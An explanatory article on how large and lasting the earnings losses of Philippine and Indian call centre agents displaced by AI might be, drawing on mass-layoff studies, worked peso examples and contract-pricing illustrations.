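# Long-run earnings losses of offshore customer service workers displaced by AI

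## What is an earnings scar, and how does offshore customer service work?

An earnings scar is the gap between what a worker earns years after losing a job and what they would have earned had they kept it. Workers who lose steady jobs in mass layoffs often have such a gap for a decade or more. Offshore customer service means handling calls, chats and emails for companies in other countries. Workers in the Philippines and India do much of it. The industry calls these workers agents, which are different from AI agents, software that acts on its own. AI can already do many of a customer service agent's tasks, and if it takes over most of them, many agents could lose their jobs. Nobody knows how long their pay would take to recover, because no known study has followed laid-off offshore agents over many years.

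### One agent's case

Christopher Bautista had worked in Philippine call centres for nearly two decades when the client for his technical support desk ended its contract in November 2023. By his account, his employer put him and about 70 others on "floating status", which kept them employed but without work or pay. He waited six months for a new assignment, then left for a job in sales. His story appears in *The world's call centre capital is gripped by AI fear* (The News, 2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Bautista expects AI to take over such jobs, but the report gives no reason for the client's decision.

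It also doesn't give his pay in either job, so the rest of this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent earns 30,000 pesos a month, within the range of 15,000 to over 120,000 that Fortune (2026) gives for Filipino call centre workers, and that this monthly pay would have risen by 1,000 pesos with each year in the job. The client leaves, and the agent goes six months without wages, which costs about 180,000 pesos. The agent then takes a sales job that pays 6,000 pesos a month less than the old job would have paid by then, and the gap never closes.

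The 180,000 pesos of income lost while unemployed is painful and easy to see, but that loss stops when the new job starts. The earnings scar is the 6,000 pesos a month by which the new job pays less than the old one. It adds up to 72,000 pesos a year, so after two and a half years in sales it has cost as much as the period of unemployment. By the tenth anniversary of the job loss it has cost 684,000 pesos, nearly four times as much.

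Displacement means losing a job because the employer cuts or closes the work, not because of the worker's own conduct or choice. Bautista was in effect displaced, but because he formally resigned, his employer could easily record him under attrition, the share of workers who leave in a year for any reason other than layoff. Floating status makes this kind of misclassification likely. MEXC's *After back-to-back disasters, 400 Cebu BPO workers face job uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a temporary layoff without pay that can last up to six months, during which the worker may not look for similar work. Few households can go that long without pay. People who leave in the fourth month have in effect lost their jobs, but a count of formal layoffs will miss them.

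The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same worker without the job loss. Comparing pay before and after the loss gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the raises the worker would have received. Six years on, the agent in the illustration earns 30,000 pesos a month again, which looks like a full recovery, but the old job would by then have paid 36,000, so the agent is still 6,000 pesos a month worse off.

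Nobody can observe that 36,000, so researchers estimate it. A mass-layoff study follows workers from firms that shrink sharply and compares them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The comparison works best when the firm has little say in who leaves, because workers chosen for weak performance would have earned less anyway. The loss of a client only partly meets this condition. The whole team loses its work at once, strong and weak agents alike, but the firm still decides whom to move to other clients. Bautista was waiting for such a move. If the firm reassigns the strongest agents first, those left floating are weaker on average, and part of any later shortfall in their pay reflects that difference rather than the job loss.

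AI complicates this measure because it may also change the pay of workers who keep their jobs. Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) warn in *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank case study, that software that neutralises an agent's accent could let cheaper countries compete for voice work and push down its wages. Suppose pay in the old job had stalled at 30,000 pesos for that reason. After six years the illustrated scar would be zero, although the agent's actual pay would be unchanged. A scar therefore measures only what losing the job cost the worker, not the total cost of AI to them. The two amounts can differ greatly in an industry where AI affects everyone.

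### Clients, accounts and night shifts

In business process outsourcing (BPO), a company pays an outside firm, often abroad, to do work such as customer service or payroll. In offshore customer service, the foreign company is called the client, and its customers' calls, chats and emails are handled by agents in a workplace called a contact centre. The agents work for the outsourcing firm but may spend years speaking in the client's name. Some foreign companies instead run their own offshore offices, known as captive centres.

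Clients buy this service mainly because it is cheap. Fortune's range for Filipino pay is about $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 for call centre workers in the United States. Bjurman Bergman and Wang also cite the Philippines' large English-speaking workforce and its cultural closeness to the United States, which is home to nearly three-quarters of Philippine contact centre clients. Most of the contact centre firms are foreign-owned too, so decisions about these jobs tend to be made far from the people who hold them. Concentrix, one of the largest firms, employed 100,000 people at 51 Philippine sites in 2024, according to The News.

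The Philippine outsourcing industry, known as IT-BPM, includes back-office work and IT services as well as customer service. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). A trade association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and business process management, according to Quiambao's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026), but this includes people who process documents and never speak to a customer. For India, *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the government policy think tank NITI Aayog, estimates that there were 2 to 2.5 million customer experience workers in 2023.

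Inside a contact centre, the unit that matters is the account, meaning all the work a firm does for one client. A team normally belongs to one account. On one Manila floor that Bloomberg's reporters visited, many agents wore polo shirts with the customer's brand and spent their shifts persuading callers not to cancel their mobile plans. Many centres also rank the work by difficulty, as Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe:

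- Level 1 agents handle basic requests, such as retail support and logistics.
- Level 2 agents are specialists in a client's line of business, such as hotels or rental cars.
- Level 3 agents take the work where trust counts most, including fraud prevention and complaints that reach executives.

Agents move up by learning more, and some of what they learn is useful only on the account they work on. This matters for the scar because one reason displaced workers earn less is that their old skills don't raise their pay in the new job. It is hard to say how much of an agent's knowledge is tied to one account. The head of the firm that runs the Manila floor told Bloomberg that new staff used to need 90 days to get ready for live calls, and that practice calls with ChatGPT had cut this to about a month. If a beginner can learn an account in one to three months, a level 1 agent who loses the account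 probably loses only a modest amount of useful knowledge. The loss would be larger for someone who has spent eight years on one airline's fare rules.

Accounts can end quickly. TaskUs, an outsourcing firm listed in the United States, warns investors that clients may terminate contracts early or not renew them. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* illustrates the usual outcomes for staff with an example from a workers' network, in which companies brought in software that scores customer calls automatically. Of the hundreds of quality assurance staff affected, some moved to other work, some went on floating status and some lost their jobs. These outcomes affect later earnings very differently. A reassigned agent may lose almost nothing, so the number of people whose account closes is an upper limit on the number displaced by closures, and the true figure could be well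 below it.

Most of the work also happens at night. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), which Hiru News reposted, describes Paul Ponce, an agent in Greater Manila who starts at about 10pm because his clients are in the United States, and Shahid Khan, who works from 8pm to 5am in Bengaluru. Some of an agent's pay presumably makes up for these hours, and a displaced agent who takes a lower-paid daytime job can sleep at night again. An earnings scar measures only the lost money, so it may somewhat overstate this group's loss in well-being.

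### What the client pays for

The client pays a rate for each full-time agent on the account under an older contract, but pays for results under an outcome contract, such as a fixed price for each customer problem resolved. The type of contract determines who gains when software makes agents faster.

In an invented example, an account has 100 agents who resolve 100,000 customer contacts a month. The client pays the outsourcing firm $2,000 per agent, and each agent costs the firm $1,400. A new tool then lets 80 agents do the same work. The example leaves out the cost of the tool.

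| Per month | Before the tool | After, priced per agent | After, priced at $2 per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Contacts resolved | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Client pays | $200,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Agents cost the firm | $140,000 | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| Left for the firm | $60,000 | $48,000 | $88,000 |

When clients pay per agent, a firm's revenue is proportional to its headcount. If the firm installs an AI tool and lays off 20 of its 100 agents, it loses a fifth of its revenue and a fifth of its margin, so it has a strong reason to cut jobs slowly, although the client wants fewer agents. When clients pay per contact, revenue depends on how many problems get resolved, and the same layoffs raise the firm's margin by almost half, so the firm wants them too.

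The firm is unlikely to keep the whole $88,000 for long. Clients often require guaranteed cost reductions every year, as Bjurman Bergman and Wang report, and a client that learns about the tool will ask for a lower price per contact at the next renewal. The same pressure exists under per-agent pricing, where the client can order fewer agents. So per-agent pricing slows job losses more than it prevents them, and neither contract helps an agent whose client leaves the firm.

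The number of agents may not fall even if each contact takes less of their time. If cheaper service led the client to offer more of it, and volume rose to 125,000 contacts a month, the account would need 100 agents again. More generally, Bjurman Bergman and Wang write that if AI makes workers twice as productive and demand less than doubles, demand for human working hours falls.

Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, as saying that providers are moving from per-employee contracts to outcome-based ones as AI raises productivity. Under the older model, a larger contract usually required more recruits. *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis for companies that buy these services, also describes AI as changing how they negotiate contracts and price the work. Neither source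 estimates how much of the industry has switched, which will partly determine how fast jobs disappear.

### From exposed tasks to lost earnings

AI exposure is how far the tasks of an occupation overlap with what AI can do. Customer service is very highly exposed. Fortune cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks have high automation potential. But exposure alone is a poor predictor of who loses a job, because job loss also depends on complementarity, which is how likely AI is to assist the workers in an exposed occupation instead of replacing them. A level 1 agent who resets passwords has high exposure and low complementarity, while a fraud specialist may use much the same software and become more valuable.

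Turnover in contact centres is high, so a firm that needs fewer agents can often reduce its workforce by not replacing those who leave. Nobody is displaced in that case, but some people who would have been hired miss out on a job.

The kind of work displaced agents find next matters as much as how many are displaced. Contact centre jobs are mostly formal, but workers in both countries often fall back on informal work, which is outside social insurance and labour law and includes much self-employment. An agent who goes from a payroll job to driving for an app may lose pay, social insurance contributions and legal protections, and may also drop out of the records researchers use to measure earnings scars.

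Any estimate of what AI could cost offshore agents has to start from evidence on other workers. The best evidence on the size of earnings scars comes from mass-layoff studies, mostly in rich countries, of people who typically had years of tenure in a steady job. It is uncertain whether their losses carry over to offshore agents, who are young and change employers often, and whose losses could be larger or smaller. The number of people displaced is at least as uncertain. NITI Aayog's scenarios for Indian customer service in 2031 range from 1.8 million jobs, a substantial loss, to 3.1 million, a large gain.

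The right remedy depends on how the loss is spread over time as well as on its size. Severance pay is money an employer must pay a worker it lays off, usually based on years of service. Six months' wages in severance would have covered the entire period without pay for the agent in the example, but only about a fifth of the ten-year loss. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, is aimed at the other four-fifths. If scars among agents turn out to be small or short, severance alone would cover most of the loss.

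## How much do laid-off workers lose, and why do the losses last?

The best-known studies of mass layoffs followed workers who had held steady jobs in the United States or Europe. Five years after the layoff, their earnings losses are typically 10% to 30% of their old pay, and in the longest records part of the loss remains after 20 years. Economists agree more about the size of these losses than about their causes. The causes matter here because some of them may not apply to offshore customer service workers.

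### How a mass-layoff study works

Researchers first look for firms that shrank sharply and stayed small. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. In their study, a firm had a mass layoff in a given year if it met four conditions:

- It had at least 50 employees two years earlier.
- Its workforce shrank by 30% to 99% over those two years.
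- Its workforce at the start of the two years was at most 130% of what it had been a year before that.
- One year after the layoff, its workforce was still below 90% of the starting level.

The third condition leaves out firms that had just taken on a temporary surge of staff, and the fourth leaves out firms that soon hired again. The 99% limit leaves out complete closures, even though they are the clearest mass layoffs, because some firms that vanish from the records have not closed. They disappear because the link between one year's records and the next has broken.

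Davis and von Wachter's main estimates cover men aged 50 or younger whose main employer paid them in each of the three years before the layoff and then stopped. A worker who has stayed three years probably expected to stay longer, so one who leaves during a mass layoff is unlikely to have chosen to.

Measuring the loss then requires an estimate of what each displaced worker would have earned otherwise. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) grouped workers by year, sex and industry. Within each group, they used past earnings, age, tenure and employer size to estimate each worker's likelihood of being displaced, then paired each displaced worker with the non-displaced worker whose likelihood was closest. They also excluded layoffs in which more than a fifth of the workers moved together to another firm, because those may be mergers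 or outsourcing deals. In customer service, this rule would exclude cases where agents follow a client's account to a rival contact centre.

Finally, the researchers estimate the gap for each year before and after the layoff. Bertheau and colleagues use this equation, which economists call an event study:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ γₖ · 1{t = tᵢ* + k} + Σₖ θₖ · 1{t = tᵢ* + k} · Displacedᵢ + Xᵢₜ′β + rᵢₜ

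- yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in year t, which is zero if the worker had no job.
- αᵢ is a constant for each worker. It absorbs everything lasting about that person, such as ability.
- λₜ does the same for each calendar year, so that a recession that hits everyone doesn't count as an effect of the layoff.
- tᵢ* is the year of the layoff, and k counts the years from it, from −5 to 5. The term 1{t = tᵢ* + k} equals 1 in the year that lies k years from the layoff and 0 in all other years.
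- γₖ is the path that both groups share around the layoff year. Everyone in the sample had a steady job just before it, so some people in both groups would have lost ground afterwards anyway.
- Displacedᵢ equals 1 for displaced workers and 0 for their matches. This makes θₖ the extra change in displaced workers' earnings k years from the layoff, measured from a base three years before it.
- Xᵢₜ′β adjusts for age, and rᵢₜ is whatever remains.

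Suppose a displaced worker and the match both earned $30,000 three years before the layoff. Five years after the layoff, the displaced worker earns $27,000 and the match earns $33,000. The worker's pay has fallen by $3,000 while the match's has risen by $3,000, so θ₅ is −$6,000. Most studies divide this by the original $30,000 and report a loss of 20%, although the worker's own pay fell by only 10%. As a share of what the match now earns, the same loss is 18%. The choice of base makes a larger difference where wages grow quickly, so any projection that uses these percentages has to apply them to the base used to calculate them.

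θₖ measures the effect of the layoff only if the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel without it. Researchers can check for parallel movement only in the years before the layoff.

### How large the losses are

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania, whose western half had double-digit unemployment in the 1980s. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) followed the quarterly earnings of 9,568 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed, all with at least six years of tenure. Six years after a mass layoff, displaced workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay, and their earnings recovered little after the third year. People who left firms that were not shrinking sharply caught up within three to five years. In the published version, Jacobson, LaLonde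 and Sullivan (1993) add that the losses depended only slightly on age and sex.

The Pennsylvania workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff. By their last quarter on the job, they were earning about $1,000 less than expected, and temporary layoffs had become more common. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller if they had used only one year of earlier earnings for comparison. Studies of contact centres face the same problem, because an agent whose account is failing may spend months on floating status without pay before the job formally ends. The right baseline is the agent's normal pay from well before then.

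Davis and von Wachter followed displaced men across the whole country for up to 20 years, which let them add up the loss over much of a career. They discount later losses, since a dollar lost in ten years costs less than a dollar lost today:

Present value = Σₛ₌₁…₁₀ Lₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹ + Σₛ₌₁₁…₂₀ L₁₀ (1 − d)ˢ⁻¹⁰ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹

Here Lₛ is the average loss in year s, r is a real interest rate of 5%, and d is the rate at which losses shrink each year after the tenth. Many of the men lost their jobs too recently to have 20 years of records afterward, so the second sum projects their later losses using the average rate of decline.

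Men displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of prior earnings in present value, compared with 2.8 years for those displaced when it was above 8%. If their pay had otherwise stayed flat, 20 years of earnings would be worth about 13 years' pay at this discount rate, so the losses come to roughly 11% and 21% of the total. Men displaced in expansions lost 25% of their old pay in the first year and about 10% from the tenth year on. Those displaced in recessions lost 39% in the first year and were still losing 15% to 20% between years 10 and 20.

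Losses shrank at about the same pace in good times and bad, which suggests that the labour market at the time of the layoff determines the size of the initial loss. If AI led many contact centres in one city to lay off their workers within a few months, the recession figures would probably be the better guide to those workers' losses, even if unemployment were low in the rest of the country. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost about $700 a quarter more over the long run than those displaced around Philadelphia, where unemployment was much lower. But they estimate that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average long-term loss by only 30%.

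Bertheau and colleagues used the same method to study layoffs in seven European countries, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. In the table, earnings losses are percentages of previous pay and include people without work. Wage losses cover only people who found jobs, and the last column gives the part of the wage loss that comes from moving to employers who pay everyone less.

| Country | Earnings loss after 1 year | Earnings loss after 5 years | Fall in employment after 5 years | Daily wage loss after 5 years | Part of wage loss due to lower-paying employers |
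|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | about 4% | 44% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | about 8% | 51% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | about 7% | 68% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | about 12% | 57% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | about 5% | about 100% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | about 7% | 49% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | about 17% | 35% |

Bertheau and colleagues describe earnings losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal as three times those in Denmark and Sweden, though the ratio in their five-year estimates is between two and three. The country where a worker loses a job matters about as much as the job loss itself, so any single figure may not apply to workers in Manila or Bengaluru.

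### Time out of work

Right after a layoff, most of the loss comes from not working. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied 2,690 workers in Washington State who, between 2008 and 2010, lost jobs they had held for at least six years. Washington's records, unusually, include hours as well as pay. In the first quarter after the layoff, reduced hours accounted for about three-quarters of the lost earnings. Five years later, the workers were earning about 16% less than the comparison group, and hours accounted for only about 30% of that gap. Nearly all of the rest came from lower hourly wages, which fell by about 13% at the layoff and hardly recovered.

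Estimates for Germany depend on how researchers treat people who disappear from the records. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) followed men displaced from West German establishments and found that their earnings were still about 15% lower after ten years. In the long run, displaced men worked about 30 fewer days a year than the similar men they were compared with. That estimate counts everyone without a record as not working, but some of them had become self-employed, taken government jobs or moved abroad. Excluding worker-years without a record shrinks the gap after ten years to about ten days a year, and lower wages then explain about two-thirds of the lost earnings.

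In southern Europe, wages fell no more than elsewhere, except in Spain, but many displaced workers never went back to work. Bertheau and colleagues attribute 75% to 80% of the fall in employment in Italy, Spain and Portugal to permanent withdrawal, which was more common among women. They judge that gaps in the data on self-employment and public jobs probably explain little of the difference between countries. This would be much harder to judge in a country where many laid-off workers turn to informal work.

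Government help with finding work might explain why laid-off workers lose less in some countries. In an earlier version of their study, *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (2022), Bertheau and colleagues looked at active labour market policy, meaning public spending on measures such as training, job-search services and hiring incentives. For each country and layoff year, they compared the earnings loss three years after layoff with the share of labour market spending that went to these policies. Where the share was 10 percentage points higher, the loss was about 4 points smaller. The difference was about 5 points after they controlled for country, year, economic conditions and other institutions, though the margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 9 points. Spending on training accounted for the result. Union coverage, employment protection and the generosity of unemployment benefits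 did little to predict the size of the loss.

When unemployment jumps, spending on benefits jumps too, so the active share falls just when layoffs do the most damage. A low active share could therefore coincide with large earnings losses even if training did nothing. Bertheau and colleagues control for the unemployment rate and get similar results when they measure the spending against GDP, which addresses much of this problem. But governments that spend more on training may also do other useful things. VATT's *Earnings declines following job loss in mass layoffs differ between countries* (2022), a press release from a Finnish research institute that took part in the study, has a heading to the effect that such policies can lower earnings losses. That is a stronger claim than a correlation across seven countries can support. The researchers call the evidence descriptive, and their revised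 paper leaves the analysis out.

### Moving to an employer that pays less

People who do find work usually earn less in it, and this is the part of the loss that lasts longest in most countries. One reason is that some employers pay more than others for the same worker. To measure this employer pay premium, economists split pay into parts:

ln wᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + λₜ + Xᵢₜ′β + uᵢₜ

The left side is the logarithm of the worker's wage. The worker part, αᵢ, is what worker i carries from job to job. The employer part, ψⱼ, is what employer j adds to the pay of everyone who works there. The remaining terms cover the calendar year, age and chance. Economists call this the AKM model, after its inventors, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis.

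Researchers separate the two parts by studying people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically take a 10% cut, and workers who move the other way typically gain 10%, then firm A pays any given worker about 10% more than firm B does. Researchers estimate a pay premium for each employer this way, then rerun the event study using the premium instead of earnings. Five years after displacement in Austria, the premium had fallen by 6.4 log points and wages by 11.2. (A log point is close to 1% for small changes.) Dividing 6.4 by 11.2 gives the 57% in the table.

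The method's estimates are noisy because few workers move between any two firms, and this noise is known to make employers look more different from each other than they are. Schmieder and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling 30 years of German data. Their findings also hold when they estimate the premiums separately for two halves of the workforce and use one set of estimates to correct the other.

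In Germany, losing the employer's pay premium explains most of the lasting wage loss. Displaced men moved to establishments whose premium was about 6 log points lower, and they made up very little of this over the next 15 years. Men from the fifth of establishments with the lowest premiums lost no premium and had no permanent wage loss, while men from the top fifth lost more than 10 log points of premium and never got it back. If this holds elsewhere, a displaced agent's lasting wage loss depends heavily on whether contact centres pay more than the other employers who would hire the same person.

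In Washington State, however, lost premiums explain only 17% of the fall in hourly wages. Lachowska and colleagues found that 70% of displaced workers moved to employers with a similar or higher premium but still took substantial pay cuts. A worker who moved between two employers with equal premiums could expect to lose about 17 log points.

The two studies differ mainly in the kind of employer people moved to. In both places, many displaced workers came from high-premium employers. In Washington, 42% came from the top fifth of employers ranked by premium, and more than two-thirds of those workers were at another top-fifth employer two years later. German workers tended to move further down the ranking. Among the 30% of displaced Washington workers who moved down, the premium accounted for 64% of the wage loss, much closer to the German result. Schmieder and colleagues say their breakdown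 by the old employer's premium partly reconciles the two studies.

It is less clear why the Germans fell further. Lachowska and colleagues found that differences in samples or statistical models could not account for the gap. They speculate that formal occupational training in Germany gives workers skills that many employers value, so less of their pay depends on one job. This could explain why other causes matter less in Germany, but not why German workers end up at worse-paying firms. The state of the economy probably plays some part too, since the Washington study covers layoffs in one deep recession, while the German study covers three decades.

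The share ranges from 17% in Washington to about 100% in Portugal, so estimating it for the Philippines or India requires local pay data.

### Lost matches and lost skills

The loss of a good match was the largest cause of lower wages in Washington, accounting for 57% of the fall. A match effect is the extra pay a worker gets at one particular employer, beyond what the worker's general ability and the employer's overall pay level would predict. To estimate it, Lachowska and colleagues averaged each worker's pay at each employer, after adjusting for tenure and calendar year, and then subtracted the parts due to the worker alone and the employer alone.

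This part is whatever the other two do not explain, and it can have more than one source. The worker's talents may have suited the employer unusually well, or the firm's internal pay rules may have raised the worker's pay above what other firms would offer. With enough searching, the worker might find another good fit, but may never again find a firm with such favourable pay rules.

Good matches also take time to find, since people try jobs and stay in the ones that suit them. The Washington workers had spent at least six years with one employer. An agent who has been at a contact centre for 18 months has had less time to find an unusually good match, so they probably have less of this kind of pay to lose.

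The remaining 26% of the Washington wage loss is a direct effect of displacement. It includes lost seniority, any stigma that employers attach to laid-off workers, and the lost value of skills that had raised a worker's pay year by year but were useful only at the old firm.

The most intuitive explanation for lasting losses is that workers' skills are tied to an industry or occupation, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Pennsylvania, manufacturing workers who left the sector lost 38% of their expected earnings. Those who stayed lost about 20% if they found work in the same narrow industry and 18% if they moved to a different one. If detailed industry knowledge were the main factor, workers who returned to the same narrow industry should have lost less than those who switched. Even people who went back to nearly identical work lost a fifth of their pay, so most of that loss must have had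 another cause. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of staying in manufacturing, because manufacturers may have rehired the strongest candidates.

Schmieder and colleagues found that changing industry and occupation explains part of the German wage loss, but less than the employer premium does. The premium also accounts for much of that part, since workers who change industry often move to a lower-paying firm at the same time. All these workers could at least look for similar work elsewhere. Customer service agents may not be able to if technology removes their occupation, so their losses could be larger than these estimates suggest.

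Skills can also fade while a person is out of work, which *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* lists as one possible explanation. Displaced German men who went straight into a new job lost about 5 log points of wages at first, and most of that loss disappeared over time. Those who were out of work for one to three months lost about 10 log points and were still down 6 after five years. Longer gaps went with larger losses. This may be partly because people with poor prospects take longer to find work. Even if time out of work itself lowers wages, fading skills explain only part of the extra loss, because much of it comes from taking jobs at lower-paying employers.

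If the pattern carries over to the Philippines, the months that agents spend on floating status could make their scars worse.

### Does the method exaggerate the losses?

The losses are unlikely to arise just because firms lay off their weakest workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. Worker constants remove differences in ability that never change, but they don't help if firms choose people whose performance has recently declined. Jacobson and colleagues argue that if the decline were a run of bad luck, it should fade after the layoff about as fast as it built up before it. They find almost no gap more than three or four years before the layoff, so bad luck can't explain a large gap six years after it. A permanent decline in performance is harder to rule out, but two checks make it an unlikely explanation. When Jacobson and colleagues let each worker's pay grow at its own rate, the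 estimated loss got larger. And when Davis and von Wachter counted only firms that shed at least 80% of their staff, which had little room to choose whom to lay off, the losses were similar to those at the 30% threshold.

Mass-layoff samples also include some people who left by choice. People who left healthier Pennsylvania firms recovered quickly, which suggests that those who leave by choice lose less than laid-off workers. Including them therefore probably makes the estimated losses too small.

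The choice of comparison group is a more serious problem. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at their firms until the end of 1986, and Lachowska and colleagues required their comparison workers to keep the same employer until the end of 2014. Both rules select workers based on what happened to them later. A worker who escapes one layoff may fall ill, lose the job in the next layoff, or quit for something worse. Leaving such people out overstates what displaced workers would have earned had they not been laid off. When Bertheau and colleagues applied the same rule to their European data, estimated losses more than doubled in Denmark, France and Italy.

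Jacobson and colleagues chose the rule because they wanted to know what a worker loses compared with being able to keep the job indefinitely. The rule suits that question, but an earnings scar is measured against someone who keeps a job today and still runs the ordinary risks of losing it later. The estimates that best fit this definition come from the seven European countries and from Germany, where comparison workers could lose their jobs in later years. These estimates still show lasting losses of 11% to 33%. Turnover in contact centres is high, so a comparison with agents who never leave would be badly misleading.

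These differences are one reason published estimates vary so much. In 18 studies that Bertheau and colleagues list, losses after five years range from 6% to 36%. Workers lose 23% in one of the Danish studies and 9% in one of the Italian studies. Comparing those two would suggest that Danes lose more than Italians, but the common design shows the opposite.

Estimated losses also depend on whether the comparison workers come from the same firm. Jacobson and colleagues found losses about 20% smaller when they compared displaced workers with coworkers who kept their jobs in the same layoff, because those coworkers' pay had suffered too. This choice could matter more with AI. If AI also reduces the pay of agents who keep their jobs, only a comparison with workers in other industries would count that reduction as part of the loss.

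The last weakness, and the most important for offshore agents, is that these studies exclude workers with short tenure. All require at least three years in the job, and the Pennsylvania and Washington studies require six. Davis and von Wachter's main sample represents only about a third of male employees aged 50 or younger in the industries they cover. They note that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial harm, and that they deliberately study job losses that are often harmful. In the United States between 2007 and 2009, more people were displaced from jobs they had held for less than three years (8.5 million) than from longer-held jobs (6.9 million).

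Workers with shorter tenure also lose earnings, though the losses are slightly smaller for men with three to five years in the job than for those with six or more. Davis and von Wachter also report, from earlier research on the same records, that workers with less than three years of tenure suffer declines in annual earnings that are not negligible. They don't say how large these declines are or how long they last. A projection for agents with a year or two of tenure should therefore start below the headline estimates, but how far below is largely a matter of judgement.

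## Do workers lose more when technology removes the occupation?

Workers who lose jobs in occupations that technology is shrinking seem to lose more earnings than other displaced workers. In the most direct US comparison, their loss after ten years is about twice as large. But many people in a shrinking occupation are never laid off, and when the decline takes decades, the average loss across all its workers is only a few percent of career earnings. Which result better fits offshore agents depends largely on how fast their work disappears.

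### When there is no similar job to return to

After an ordinary layoff, the worker's occupation still exists at other firms. An agent whose client leaves can apply to a rival contact centre, where years of experience with angry customers are still useful. If software takes over that work for most clients at about the same time, that experience loses its value at every contact centre, and the agent has to start near the bottom of another occupation.

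Few occupations vanish completely, but the jobs that remain often require new skills. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) used US job advertisements to measure how much employers' computer and software requirements grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. It compared this growth with the change in workers' earnings after they lost jobs in that occupation. Earnings losses were largest where the requirements had grown fastest. According to Braxton and Taska's summary of the research, workers who switched occupations drove this result. They lacked the skills that new jobs in their old occupation required, so they moved to lower-paid work where their existing skills were still useful.

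Something similar could happen to customer service workers even if their occupation survives. If the remaining jobs consist of supervising AI agents and handling complaints that software can't resolve, a displaced level 1 agent might not qualify for the vacancies.

Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. If that is right, the estimates in ordinary mass-layoff studies already include substantial losses from technological change, so adding a full technology penalty would count some of those losses twice.

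Technology that makes workers more productive can also hurt some of them. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linked the results to US earnings records. Labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. Labour-augmenting technologies raised an occupation's employment and total wages, but predicted losses for older or highly paid people already in it. High complementarity may therefore protect an occupation more than the people already in it.

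### The Goldman Sachs study

In April 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of what happens to American workers after technology shrinks their occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) describes their method in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Mei and Rindels used two long-running government surveys that follow more than 20,000 people, one covering people born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other people born in the 1980s. They identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most steeply in each decade since 1980, and counted people who lost jobs in those occupations as "technology-displaced".

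Workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than people displaced from more stable occupations, and their real earnings loss when re-employed was over 3% larger. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, adds that the initial loss for other displaced workers was negligible. Over the ten years after losing their jobs, technology-displaced workers saw their real earnings grow nearly 10 percentage points less than those of workers who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

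For example, suppose workers in all three groups start at $30,000. Over ten years, real earnings grow by 30% to $39,000 for never-displaced workers, by 25% to $37,500 for other displaced workers, and by 20% to $36,000 for technology-displaced workers. Technology-displaced workers then earn $3,000 less than never-displaced workers, a gap equal to 10% of their old pay. This assumes that growth is measured from pay before the job loss. If it is measured from the first pay in the new job, the initial loss of about 3% adds to the gap. It is unclear from the press accounts which baseline was used, and Wallace describes the 10 points as a gap in earnings, not in growth.

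Even 10 points is at the low end of the losses in mass-layoff studies. One likely reason is that those studies require years of tenure, while Mei and Rindels also included people who had held their jobs only briefly and who fared better. Including them makes the study more relevant to contact centres, but it also makes the technology penalty hard to apply to the mass-layoff estimates. A 15% loss from a mass-layoff study could become 20% if the penalty is a fixed 5 points, or 30% if the penalty doubles the loss.

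Mei and Rindels attribute the extra loss mainly to workers' new jobs, which tended to be more routine and to require fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. Those displaced between ages 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, bought homes later and were less likely to be married at any given age. Recessions widened the gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers by about three weeks in time unemployed, and by 5 points in both the risk of losing work again and the risk of leaving the labour force.

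In the United States, younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers. Offshore agents are mostly young and work in large cities, which is a reason to expect smaller losses. But the young Americans did better because they changed occupations readily and moved into more analytical work, so the same will be true of offshore agents only where they can get such jobs. Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing their jobs gained about 2 percentage points more in wages over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that difference may be because more motivated people sign up for training.

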